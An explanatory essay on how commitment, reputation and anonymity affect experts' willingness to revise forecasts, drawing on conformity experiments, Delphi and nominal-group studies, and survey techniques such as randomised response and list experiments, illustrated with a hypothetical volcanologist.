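In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tested whether people who commit themselves to an answer keep it when others disagree. They used a task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a student says which of three lines matches a fourth. The right answer is obvious, but on 12 of 18 cards everyone else, secretly working for the experimenter, gives the same wrong one. Most of the 101 students went through the cards twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, so they faced a unanimous wrong majority 24 times.

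Some students sat in the same room as three of these accomplices. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and watched lights that supposedly showed the other participants' answers. In both arrangements, some students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. They wrote it either on a sheet that they didn't sign and later threw away, or on a sheet that they signed and knew the experimenter would collect. One group behind partitions wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy writing tablet, and wiped it clean after each card.

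The table shows how many times out of 24 the average student went along with the wrong majority.

| Before learning the others' answers, students | Same room | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it | Not tried | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer down made a large difference, but signing it added nothing. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students with unsigned sheets still felt that somebody might read them. Only the pad was fully private, and students who used it made about a third fewer errors, so some of the effect seems to occur even when nobody else will see the answer. With 11 to 13 students in each group, the smaller differences are unreliable. The experiment also tested only a mild form of publicity, because nobody but the experimenter saw the signed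 sheets.

Commitment helped these students because they had seen correctly and the majority was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard explain that people expect themselves to stand by their own judgment, and that this offsets the pressure to agree with the group. People would feel the same expectation if the group were right. Having written down a well-founded warning will help Marta resist colleagues who press her to drop it, but if they have found a fault in her gas sensor, it may make her slower to admit the mistake.

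Giving in can also become a habit. Students who started with the memory cards, where they were less sure of themselves, made more of these errors over the whole session than students who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12).

### A bowl of peas

The economists Falk and Zimmermann studied the case in which the outside information is good. In one experiment in *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl and could earn up to 10 euros for accuracy. The bowl held 3,000. Half of the participants first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter came round and recorded. The other half only looked at the bowl for about as long. Before giving a final estimate, everyone learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth.

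Only 5 of the 28 people who had written an estimate were closer to the truth than the hint of 2,615 peas. Yet 28 percent of this group finished within 300 peas of the hint, compared with 54 percent of those who had only looked. The writers' final estimates were also, on average, 512 peas further from the truth than the other group's. The study was small and the estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

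People who only looked at the bowl may never have settled on a number. If so, they followed the hint because they had no estimate of their own to weigh against it, and the experiment shows the effect of forming an opinion as much as that of declaring it. Falk and Zimmermann rule out a related explanation, that writing made people try harder and so trust themselves more. Extra effort should have improved the final estimates, but they were worse.

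In a later article, *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), Falk and Zimmermann again found that writing down a first estimate substantially reduced the accuracy of the final one. They concluded that an internal desire to be consistent explains the effect well. An anonymous survey may therefore not remove the effect, because Marta would still remember her first estimate even though readers couldn't call her inconsistent.

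### When consistency passes for skill

A public forecast becomes even harder to revise if readers take a changed answer as a sign of ignorance. In Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 model, some people know the right answer and others have only unreliable hints. Everyone answers the same question twice, and the audience sees both answers but never learns the right one. People who hear forecasts of a distant catastrophe are in the same position.

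People who know the answer never change it, so anyone who changes reveals that she was unsure. Someone whose second hint contradicts her first will still repeat her first answer if

*α* × *β* ≥ 1 − 2*l*

Here *α* is the share of people who know the answer, *β* is how much she values being thought one of them (if being right is worth 1), and *l* is the probability, after both hints, that her first answer was correct. The left side is the reputation she keeps by repeating her first answer, and the right side is the accuracy she gives up.

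If Marta's first hint was 60 percent reliable and the contrary one is 80 percent reliable, her first answer has only a 27 percent chance of being right, about 45 percentage points less than if she switched. If half of all volcanologists know the answer, she will repeat her first answer when her reputation matters to her at least 0.9 times as much as being right. If nine in ten know it, she will repeat her first answer even if her reputation matters only half as much as being right. Members of a profession lose more by being seen to change their minds when the public respects that profession more.

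Falk and Zimmermann tested the idea by asking students to estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. They told everyone that the number was the same in both. In one version, 64 students made the estimates. Another 32 each chose between two of these students for a further task, knowing only how far apart each one's two estimates were, and earned more if the person they chose was accurate. Three-quarters chose the more consistent person.

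The estimators anticipated this. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among 72 students who were not competing to be chosen. The more consistent students among those 72 were also more accurate, but consistency was no longer a reliable sign of accuracy among students who wanted to be chosen. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), the published article on this idea, likewise reports that consistency goes with skill and that people act consistently because others value it.

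Sticking to an old answer no longer makes someone look clever when everyone knows the facts have changed. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that this is why politicians work so hard to explain what is different now. Marta can revise her forecast with little harm to her reputation if she can point to a doubling of gas emissions. The same revision will harm it more if she has reread her old records and found an error. Published revisions may therefore cluster around conspicuous events, even when experts change their minds at other times.

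An earlier answer can influence a later one within a single questionnaire. Falk and Zimmermann asked 48 students whether a murderer in a story they had read should stay in prison for life, and 92 percent agreed. Another 47 first had to say whether even dangerous criminals deserve a second chance, and only 68 percent of them then agreed with life imprisonment. The first question may have reminded students of an argument as well as committing them to a view. Either way, AI researchers may give a different probability of catastrophe in a survey if they first have to say whether they are optimistic about the technology.

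### Early boldness, later caution

Experts who forecast the same thing for years have a longer record to stay consistent with. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) model a manager who adjusts an investment as information arrives and wants to look like a fast learner. They predict that managers will be bold when junior and cautious when senior. Talented managers get better information, so they should respond to it more strongly. To look talented, a newcomer changes the investment more than her information justifies. Later, a large change would suggest that her earlier decisions rested on poor information, so she changes it too little.

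Prendergast and Stole predict that an experienced manager will depart too little from her own past decisions. The tests on economic forecasters mostly measured how far a forecast was from other people's. A veteran who refused to move from an unusual number would look bold by that measure, even though she was being too cautious about revising it.

The earlier formula for a forecaster who fears standing out can illustrate this caution if Marta's own last forecast replaces the consensus. Suppose she has published 10 percent, new readings raise her belief to 30 percent, and she cares equally about being accurate and staying close to her last forecast. She then moves halfway on the log-odds scale and publishes 18 percent. If nothing more happens to the volcano, her next three forecasts will be 23, 27 and 28 percent. Readers would see the danger rising for months, although the whole rise comes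 from one set of readings.

An honest forecaster's revisions have no predictable trend, because she would already have made any change she could predict. A series of revisions in one direction can still happen by luck or because the news kept getting worse, so researchers would need many such series from the same forecaster to establish that she was holding back.

### Almost right, or right too early

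Experts can also keep an old view by reinterpreting what happened. *Forecasting tournaments* describes two standard defences available to the experts Tetlock followed for his 2005 book when their forecasts failed. They could say that the predicted event almost happened, or that it would still happen and only the timing was wrong.

Either defence may be true. If the magma rose to within a kilometre of the surface and stopped, an expert who had forecast an eruption can say with some justification that it was close. But an honest forecaster has to count near misses on both sides, so someone who correctly forecast a quiet year would have to admit, on the same evidence, that she was lucky. The timing defence is harder to test, and an expert whose forecast had no date can use it indefinitely.

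Having money at stake doesn't necessarily make people more willing to revise a forecast. University of Iowa's *New study shows people are reluctant to change their minds* describes Gruca's research on students who traded real-money contracts on the box-office takings of 18 films released between 1998 and 2008. For an assignment, the students had explained the analysis behind their forecasts. When the takings for the first weekend came out, prices barely moved, and Gruca concluded that the traders were relying on their original estimates. Because the students had given both numbers and reasons, the study doesn't show which made them reluctant to revise. In laboratory research, people who have taken a stand think more narrowly in its defence, which suggests that the reasons played a part.

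### Forecasters who move often and a little

The largest body of evidence on revision comes from the US intelligence agency's tournament, which ran for four seasons from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 questions by people who worked alone and couldn't see one another's forecasts.

One study measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved each time, and how often they deliberately re-entered their existing number. In its example, a forecaster puts the chance that Syria's president will fall at 25 percent, confirms that number, raises it to 45 and then lowers it to 9. One of her four forecasts is a confirmation, and her two changes average 28 percentage points.

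The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while the least skilled tended to confirm their first judgments or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. Forecasters who made small changes owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which needed less correction.

A small step can come from a forecaster who was nearly right, or from one who is moving slowly towards a number she is reluctant to state. Marta's forecasts of 18, 23, 27 and 28 percent would count as frequent, small updates. The tournament results suggest that in scored settings small steps more often come from forecasters who were nearly right, but they don't mean that a timid reviser becomes accurate by taking smaller steps.

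Atanasov and colleagues report in Scientific American that an hour of training in prediction led forecasters to revise in smaller, more frequent steps and to forecast more accurately. They randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to the training, and they attribute part of the gain in accuracy to the smaller steps.

Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes propose that forecasting tournaments also affect people's wider opinions. They argue in their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), that tournaments reward flexible updating, so opposing sides' views should converge on the facts and become less polarised. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, summarises the paper as suggesting that habitual forecasters may become better people. However, people who sign up for months of scored forecasting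 may already be more open-minded than most, and the theory applies less to pundits who never keep score.

### Does scoring loosen the grip of an old number?

The tournament's scoring gave forecasters a good reason to revise. Atanasov and colleagues explain that the organisers carried each forecast forward and scored it every day until the forecaster changed it. If Marta came to believe 30 percent but left her forecast at 10, her expected score would be 0.04 worse on the 0–1 scale on each day she waited. Everyone could see their scores and rank during the season.

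But the study had no comparison group of unscored forecasters, so it can't show how much the scoring helped. Some people kept confirming their old numbers despite being scored, and in two of the studies above, people stuck to their estimates even with money at stake. The pea-counters earned less by ignoring the hint, and the film traders bet real money. But the pea-counters had only one session and the traders bet on one film at a time, whereas the tournament showed people their mistakes on dozens of questions. Repeated feedback probably does more to get people to revise than a reward for accuracy alone.

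Only her own standards, or readers who respect a well-explained change, give an expert a reason to revise a catastrophe probability she has stated.

### The AI 2027 forecasters

A group of forecasters who publish under their own names has revised its views on AI repeatedly. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within about two years. Their central estimates were already somewhat later than 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress was slower than in the scenario, and gave "around 2030" as his new date. The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved more slowly than predicted. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier.

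Some press coverage presented the later date as a retreat from a prediction of doom. Falk and Zimmermann's model describes this kind of penalty for revising, but the group went on revising in public anyway. The reversal in 2026 is also evidence against the idea that they were moving gradually towards a number they had believed all along.

It is hard to conclude more from one group. Nobody knows what dates its members would have given in private, so their public forecasts may have moved less than their beliefs did. Grading themselves may have made them more willing to revise, or people already willing to revise may be more likely to grade themselves. Revising openly can also become part of a forecaster's reputation, and then it does less harm than it would to an expert known for being steady. The group was also forecasting dates, and some of its predictions could be checked within a year,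 whereas a catastrophe probability comes with no early results to make forecasters reconsider.

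## Does anonymity improve group methods such as Delphi?

Experts can revise a forecast more easily if nobody can hold the old one against them. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation used this idea in a method called Delphi, in which panellists answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. An early panel estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output to a given level. Anonymity from peers is a defining feature of Delphi, but the method also changes several other things about how a group works, and any of them could explain its results.

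### A Delphi round and a nominal group session

Suppose the regional government uses Delphi to get a panel's probability that Marta's volcano will erupt within a year. A facilitator sends each panellist a questionnaire. In the classical version, as Rowe and Wright describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), panellists use the first round only to say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into precise questions. Marta then puts the probability of an eruption at 30 percent.

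The facilitator sends every panellist the median of the panel's answers, which is the middle one when they are put in order, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half. Because Marta's 30 lies above the upper quartile, the facilitator may ask for her reasons and pass them on without her name. Everyone then answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. The panel's forecast is the mean or median of the last round's answers.

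The nominal group technique has the same people meet in person. Seaver (1978) describes the steps in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*. Members write down their answers in silence, then present them to the group without discussion. They discuss the answers under a leader who keeps anyone from dominating. Each member reconsiders alone, and the organiser averages the final answers. Marta's colleagues would know her first estimate of 30 percent, but not necessarily her final one.

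### What else differs between the methods

Researchers usually compare these methods with ordinary meetings and with a plain average of separate answers. They sometimes also compare them with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay according to the right answer and the price is used as the group's forecast.

| Method | Do peers know who gave an answer? | What members learn from one another | Final answer |
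|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate answers | No | Nothing | Each person's own |
| Delphi | No | A summary of the answers, sometimes with written reasons | Each person's own, after several rounds |
| Prediction market | No | The current price | The closing price |
| Nominal group | Yes, for the first answer | Every answer, with spoken reasons | Each person's own, after discussion |
| Ordinary meeting | Yes | Whatever people choose to say | Agreed aloud |

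If Delphi panels forecast better than meetings, anonymity may be the reason, but Delphi also differs from a meeting in other ways. Panellists can revise their answers after seeing a summary that counts every member equally, and they may also read reasons that nobody would have raised aloud. To isolate the effect of anonymity, researchers would need to compare panels that differed only in whether names appeared next to the answers.

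### Delphi against meetings and averages

Delphi has a good record in comparisons of whole methods. Rowe and Wright's review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) counts five studies in which Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings, one in which they did worse, and two ties. Compared with averages of separate answers, Delphi did better in twelve studies, worse in two, and tied in two.

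Counting how often Delphi did better makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only five of the twelve studies found a significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In an early RAND experiment that Seaver describes, Delphi groups were closer to the truth than face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still be closer on at least 13 of 20 questions about 13 percent of the time.

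Some of Delphi's wins were also on measures other than accuracy. Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) had groups write a job description for dormitory counsellors, a task with no right answer. Delphi and nominal groups both produced more ideas than ordinary meetings, and members of the nominal groups were the most satisfied. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) left out two papers that didn't measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced Delphi's lead over meetings to three studies against one.

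Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, eleven for each method, and asked ten factual questions with percentages for answers, such as what share of Americans were 65 or older in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for prediction markets and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. These differences were not statistically significant, but Delphi reliably improved on the simple average of its members' first answers.

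Anonymity alone was evidently not enough to make a group accurate. Traders in the prediction markets were as anonymous to one another as Delphi panellists, yet they did little better than groups that met face to face. The traders had no way to explain why they were buying or selling, and they found the method difficult. They also earned individual prizes, whereas the other groups earned shared ones.

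One finding suggested that anonymity helps people speak up. Delphi members reported feeling freer to participate than members of ordinary meetings, even though they rated the Delphi process lower overall. Meeting members had the least confidence in their group's answers, and Graefe and Armstrong suspect that these members had noticed people holding back.

### Delphi against nominal groups

Comparing Delphi with nominal groups comes closer to testing anonymity, because both methods collect private answers before and after members exchange views. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which nominal groups did better, one in which Delphi did better, and three with no notable difference.

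Gustafson and colleagues (1973) produced the result least favourable to Delphi. They told participants a person's height and asked how many times more likely the person was to be a man than a woman, or the reverse. The nominal groups came closest to the correct ratios and the Delphi groups were furthest away. On seven of the eight items, the Delphi groups' answers became less accurate after feedback.

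The experiment also included groups that followed the same procedure as the nominal groups, discussing the question and then answering privately, except that nobody wrote down an answer beforehand. The nominal groups did better. That fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students who first wrote down their own judgment were less easily influenced by others.

Fischer found virtually no difference between methods in a similar experiment, which he reported in 1975 and published in 1981. His participants gave probabilities that a first-year student's grades would fall into each of four bands. Fischer thought much of the disagreement with Gustafson and colleagues came from how the two studies measured error. Suppose one group judges that a very tall person is 20 times more likely to be a man, and another says 40 times. The second ratio is twice the first, but as probabilities the answers are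 about 95 and 98 percent, and if the person is a man, both groups get nearly the same score. An experiment that finds no difference between methods on a probability scale could therefore miss a difference that matters for rare disasters.

The measure of error can't be the whole explanation, though. In Boje and Murnighan's *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (1978), 324 students worked on two problems adapted from Gustafson and colleagues and two from an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter. They worked alone or in groups of three, seven or eleven, and answered each problem three times. Nominal groups heard reasons aloud, and Delphi groups read everybody's written reasons, copied word for word. This time the nominal groups were the least accurate, significantly so on one of the two measures of error. People who reconsidered their answers alone did at least as well as the Delphi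 groups.

Rowe and Wright blame much of the confusion on the versions of Delphi that experimenters use. Experimenters tend to recruit students, ask almanac questions, and feed back an average without reasons. Rowe and Wright argue that such unrepresentative versions are a poor test of the method. The criticism is fair, but it applies to studies in which Delphi did better than other methods as well as to those in which it did worse.

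### An experiment that nearly isolates names

Seaver included a format between Delphi and the nominal group. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students who already knew one another, answered sets of 20 two-choice general-knowledge questions. They chose an answer, gave a probability that it was right, and answered again after learning what the others thought. Seaver rewarded them with a proper scoring rule.

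In the Delphi format, members saw the four probabilities without names and could write notes to one another. In the mixed format, members read their probabilities aloud and could state their reasons, but had no open discussion. The main difference was that mixed-format members knew who had said what. The other formats were a nominal group and a discussion that had to end in agreement.

The table gives results on the 0–1 Brier scale, where lower is better. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the four members' probabilities.

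| Format | Score of the group's average | Score of the typical member | Fall in spread | Members who switched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any contact | 0.22 | 0.25 | | |
| Delphi, names hidden | 0.21 | 0.24 | 25% | 20% |
| Mixed, names known | 0.22 | 0.24 | 26% | 17% |
| Nominal group | 0.20 | 0.22 | 27% | 20% |
| Discussion to agreement | 0.21 | 0.22 | 53% | 23% |

Hiding names made almost no visible difference. The format had no significant effect on scores, and members' estimates converged about as much whether or not they knew whose numbers they saw. Only requiring agreement had a clear effect, roughly doubling the convergence. Before any contact, the typical member scored 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50 percent to every question. Averaging the four separate answers improved accuracy more than any later exchange of views.

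The comparison still doesn't fully isolate anonymity, because Delphi members wrote their reasons while members of the mixed groups spoke them, and Delphi members had one more round. Ten groups are also too few to detect a small effect. The largest problem is that the participants were friends and fellow students, with no rank over one another and little reason to worry about disagreeing. Graefe and Armstrong also studied groups without a hierarchy, and they expect ordinary meetings to do worse when there is one. These experiments left out most of the pressure that anonymity is supposed to relieve, so anonymity may matter more on a panel that includes both Marta and her director.

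Researchers have varied other parts of Delphi among people with more at stake. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave real experts two kinds of feedback and looked at how much they changed their opinions and how many dropped out. Kloker, Straub and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Social Reputation on Retention*, examined whether giving panellists a visible reputation would keep them from leaving. But none of the experiments described here gave experts the same feedback with and without names and compared their probabilities, so there is little evidence either way on whether anonymity from peers changes the probabilities experts state.

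### Who changes their answer?

Later rounds make a panel more accurate only if the right panellists change their answers. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (1987) proposed that well-informed panellists keep their answers while poorly informed ones move towards the group average, which shifts the average towards the better-informed members' answers. Rowe and Wright (1996) found some support for this. Panellists who were more accurate in the first round changed their answers less in later rounds, and the group's average became more accurate.

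They also tested what panellists learn from. Some participants just answered again, some saw the group's mean and median, and others read reasons without any averages. Accuracy rose in all three conditions, so part of the gain that people credit to Delphi comes from answering twice. It rose most among those who read reasons. They changed their answers less than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth.

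Panellists may hold out because they are confident rather than because they know more. In Seaver's data, a member who chose a different answer from the other three switched 48 percent of the time, while members of the majority switched 15 percent of the time. Among these lone dissenters, 68 percent of those who were less sure than their opponents switched, compared with 20 percent of those who were surer.

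Much of this switching was probably sensible. If four people are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, then when three of them disagree with the fourth, the three are right about 69 percent of the time. A dissenter who knows this and has no special information should switch. Switching would be herding only if dissenters moved further than the others' answers justified, and the switching rates alone can't show whether they did.

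Other results suggest that groups do converge too far. Seaver notes that in RAND's experiments, panellists' answers moved together much more than their accuracy improved. He also asked groups for ranges that should contain an unknown percentage half the time. Averaging members' separate judgments before any contact gave ranges that contained the true value 52 percent of the time, but after members exchanged views, the figure was 34 percent. Their best guesses had moved somewhat closer to the truth, but their ranges had also drawn together, which left the averaged range too narrow. Boje and Murnighan found that both Delphi and nominal groups grew more confident over three rounds as their answers became less accurate.

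Whether later rounds help may depend on how well panellists know the subject. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study in which a panel of computing company staff and a panel of naval personnel each became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. An organiser therefore needs to know that panellists have expertise in what they are forecasting, which is hard to establish for an event that has never happened.

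### Four volcanologists and a median

Suppose the panel has four members. Marta's director says the chance of an eruption is 5 percent, two colleagues say 10 percent and Marta says 30. In an open meeting, the director speaks first, and each of the others moves halfway towards the director's number. In a Delphi, nobody knows which number is the director's, but the facilitator displays the median of 10 percent, and everyone moves halfway towards that. ("Halfway" is on the log-odds scale.)

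| | Director | First colleague | Second colleague | Marta | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| After the open meeting | 5% | 7% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 8% |
| After one Delphi revision | 7% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 11% |
| After two Delphi revisions | 8% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 10% | 10% |

Here anonymity stops the director's rank from pulling the panel's median down to 7 percent, as its supporters hope. It helps Marta much less. After two Delphi revisions her estimate is 13 percent, the same as it would have been after the open meeting, and she has learned nothing new about the volcano, only that her estimate is unusual.

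If the government sees only the last round, it will find four experts between 8 and 13 percent and conclude that they broadly agree, even though their first answers ranged from 5 to 30 percent. The median stays at 10 percent throughout, so it doesn't show the narrowing. A government that acts on the mean would see the estimated risk fall from 14 to 10 percent without any new evidence.

Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), who think organisations use Delphi too little, grant in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* that it "may also lead to conformity due to group pressure". Rowe and Wright make a similar point about feedback that consists only of averages. Deutsch and Gerard's students gave in to the group from behind partitions, which shows that people can feel outnumbered without knowing who disagrees with them.

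Marta could also refuse to move from 30 percent. Suppose the facilitator displays the mean instead of the median, and the other three each move halfway towards it every round, this time in percentage points. The mean then rises from 14 to 16 and then to 18 percent. Parenté and Anderson-Parenté thought Delphi gains accuracy this way, and the panel does improve if Marta has the best evidence. But the mean rises by the same amount if she is merely stubborn. People who have published a forecast are slower to give it up, so a panel could drift towards whoever has said the most in public, even though nobody on the panel knows whose number it is.

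### What anonymous reasons give away

Sharing reasons can help because it gives panellists something to assess besides how many people hold each view. If Marta has seen gas readings that the others haven't, the facilitator can pass them on, and her colleagues may raise their estimates from 10 percent instead of waiting for her to lower hers.

But the reasons panelists share can let status influence the group again. In the Delphi groups that Boje and Murnighan observed, as in the nominal groups, students tried to influence the others by claiming expertise that nobody could check, such as having taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank. A note that begins "having monitored this volcano for twenty years" would have the same effect on Marta's panel, and her colleagues would know who wrote it.

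A facilitator could delete such remarks, but the identity of the speaker is sometimes useful evidence. Seaver criticises Delphi for suppressing the source of each answer, which he thinks may be an important part of the feedback. If one panellist has spent twenty years on the volcano and the others have each visited once, the group should give more weight to that panellist's estimate of 30 percent. An anonymous panel can do this only if the reasons reveal who knows more. Members of a nominal group can do it because they know who is speaking, but they may also defer to the director, who has the most authority and whose knowledge may be the most out of date.

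Some variants of Delphi let participants discuss their answers between rounds. i2Insights' *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* (2023) describes RAND's online system ExpertLens, which shows participants their own answers beside a summary of the group's, lets them debate anonymously on moderated discussion boards, and then asks the questions again. Another variant keeps the submitted numbers anonymous but lets the experts talk face to face. OTexts' *The Delphi method* warns that the loudest person may then have undue influence.

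It may also be harder to persuade experts to use anonymous formats. When Seaver asked his 40 participants which format they would want for a real decision, 20 chose the nominal group, 19 chose discussion to agreement, one chose the mixed format and none chose Delphi. Graefe and Armstrong's students also liked nominal groups best. People seem to enjoy talking to one another. Boje and Murnighan's participants gave their highest ratings to the format that produced the least accurate answers.

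## Are people more candid, or less careful, when no one knows who they are?

Delphi panellists are anonymous to one another, but the facilitator usually knows who gave which answer. Survey researchers have gone further and made respondents anonymous to the researchers too. They have mostly tested this on things people would rather not admit, such as cheating or tax evasion, where an outside record sometimes shows who is telling the truth. There is no such record of what Marta privately believes about her volcano, so these studies are some of the best evidence on how anonymity affects honesty.

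### Admitting to cheating

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some anonymously and others under a promise of confidentiality. They knew independently whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 25 percent admitted it under confidentiality and 74 percent under anonymity. Even if only 40 of the 79 had cheated, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

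Ong and Weiss also told participants either that a behaviour was common or that it was rare, which made no difference. If embarrassment had been the main thing that kept people from admitting it, hearing that it was common should have helped, so the students may have been more worried about punishment. An expert who states an unpopular probability usually risks something milder, so anonymity could affect her much less. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) cites a 1993 review by the survey researcher Eleanor Singer, who concluded that offering anonymity instead of confidentiality has only modest effects.

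### Promises that backfire

Most surveys offer only confidentiality. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) pooled experiments on stronger promises of confidentiality and found that they did not generally improve response, though they helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. These results concern whether people answer, and don't show whether they answer truthfully.

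A long promise of confidentiality can also put people off. Mayer describes three experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) in which people were less willing to take part in a harmless survey when it came with elaborate assurances. The researchers suggested that people took the assurances as a sign that embarrassing questions were coming. In a telephone survey by Frey (1986), people who were reminded about confidentiality refused more questions than people who weren't, though the difference was significant only for income questions.

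A page of legal guarantees before a question about human extinction may alarm experts who had never thought of their answer as risky. Mayer recommends brief, clear assurances, and thinks an organisation's reputation for keeping its promises matters more than how the assurances are worded.

### The cost of being untraceable

*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies of college students in which complete anonymity sometimes raised reports of undesirable attributes but consistently made the students' reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means settling for any answer that gets you past the question, such as ticking the same box all the way down a page. These results challenge an assumption researchers have often made, that people who admit to more when anonymous are answering more honestly.

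Lelkes and colleagues attribute both results to the loss of accountability. A student who knows nobody can trace her questionnaire has less reason to lie, but also less reason to read the questions carefully.

Anonymity can increase admissions while making individual answers less accurate. In an invented example, 20 out of 200 students have done something embarrassing. Under confidentiality, 10 of them admit it and the other 180 students answer correctly, so the survey contains 10 wrong answers. Under anonymity, 14 of the 20 admit it, but 9 of the other 180 tick the wrong box through carelessness. The survey now shows 23 admissions, much closer to the true 20, but contains 15 wrong answers.

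Something similar could happen with probabilities. If 95 experts in an anonymous survey give an average of 5 percent and 5 others write 50 without bothering to think, the average rises to about 7 percent. An organiser who had seen 5 percent in a named survey might conclude that experts had been hiding their fears. The median would hardly move, which is one reason to report it.

Students filling in questionnaires for a researcher may be more careless than professionals answering about their own field, so anonymity could harm experts' answers less. But forming a probability takes more effort than remembering a fact about oneself, and in Tetlock's experiments, people who expected no audience wrote simpler thoughts than people who had to face a listener whose views they didn't know.

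### Hiding the answer instead of the person

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects respondents even if the researchers know their names. In one version, each of 1,000 AI researchers reads the statement "I put the catastrophe probability above 10 percent" and privately flips a coin. She answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes whatever she believes if it lands tails.

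Suppose 700 of them say yes. About 500 will have done so because of the coin, so about 200 of the 500 who answered truthfully, or 40 percent, said yes. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes was due to the coin. However, a no can only come from someone who puts the probability at 10 percent or lower, so this version doesn't protect people who would be embarrassed by a low number.

The crosswise model protects both yes and no answers to a sensitive question. It pairs that question with a harmless one to which about 25 percent of people would say yes, such as whether the respondent's mother has a birthday between October and December (Jerke, Johann and colleagues, 2019, *Too sophisticated even for highly educated survey respondents*). The respondent reports only whether her two answers are the same or different. If 40 percent of researchers hold a probability above 10 percent, then 0.4 ×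 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 55 percent, should report "same", and the organiser can calculate the 40 percent from that figure.

The protection is partial. In this example, someone who reports "different" has a 67 percent chance of being above 10 percent, compared with 18 percent for someone who reports "same".

Careless answers are also especially damaging to this method. If no researcher were above 10 percent, 75 percent should report "same". If a tenth of them answered at random, that figure would fall to 72.5 percent, and the formula would wrongly estimate that 5 percent of researchers were above 10 percent. Jerke and colleagues cite an estimate that the method produces false positives of 5 to 8 percent in practice. *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) attributes such errors to people speeding through the questionnaire and to problems with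 the harmless questions.

The older versions have problems too. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried randomised response in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys, and found that respondents were unable or unwilling to carry it out properly.

### A list experiment on catastrophe probabilities

In a list experiment, which needs no coin flip, the organiser randomly splits the experts into two groups and shows the first group four harmless statements. When Jerke and colleagues asked academics about misconduct, they used statements about having lunch with colleagues and taking handwritten notes. The second group sees the same four statements and also "I put the catastrophe probability above 10 percent". Everyone reports how many of the statements apply to them, without saying which.

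The groups were split at random, so apart from chance, only the extra statement should make their averages differ. If the first group reports 1.9 statements on average and the second 2.3, about 40 percent of the second group must have counted the extra statement. A researcher who answers "two" reveals almost nothing about herself, because she doesn't say which two statements she counted.

An expert who answers "five" reveals that her estimate is above 10 percent, and one who answers "zero" reveals that it isn't. Designers try to prevent this by including one statement that applies to nearly everybody and one that applies to hardly anyone. The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, which might not hold if an expert is startled to find human extinction listed between statements about lunch and handwritten notes.

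The main drawback is lower precision, because the harmless statements add noise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, an experiment with 1,000 experts would estimate 40 percent with a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question to the same people. The table shows how many people each method needs to match the direct question's precision when the true share is 40 percent.

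| Method | People needed |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 1,000 |
| Coin flip | 3,500 |
| Crosswise model | about 4,100 |
| List experiment | about 16,700 |

Few expert fields have 16,700 members. A list experiment on 60 volcanologists would have a margin of error of about 50 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

The organiser also learns only what share of the group is above the threshold, not each expert's probability, so an expert at 11 percent is counted the same as one at 90. She could learn more about the distribution by testing other thresholds, such as 1 percent and 50 percent, but each would need its own group of experts.

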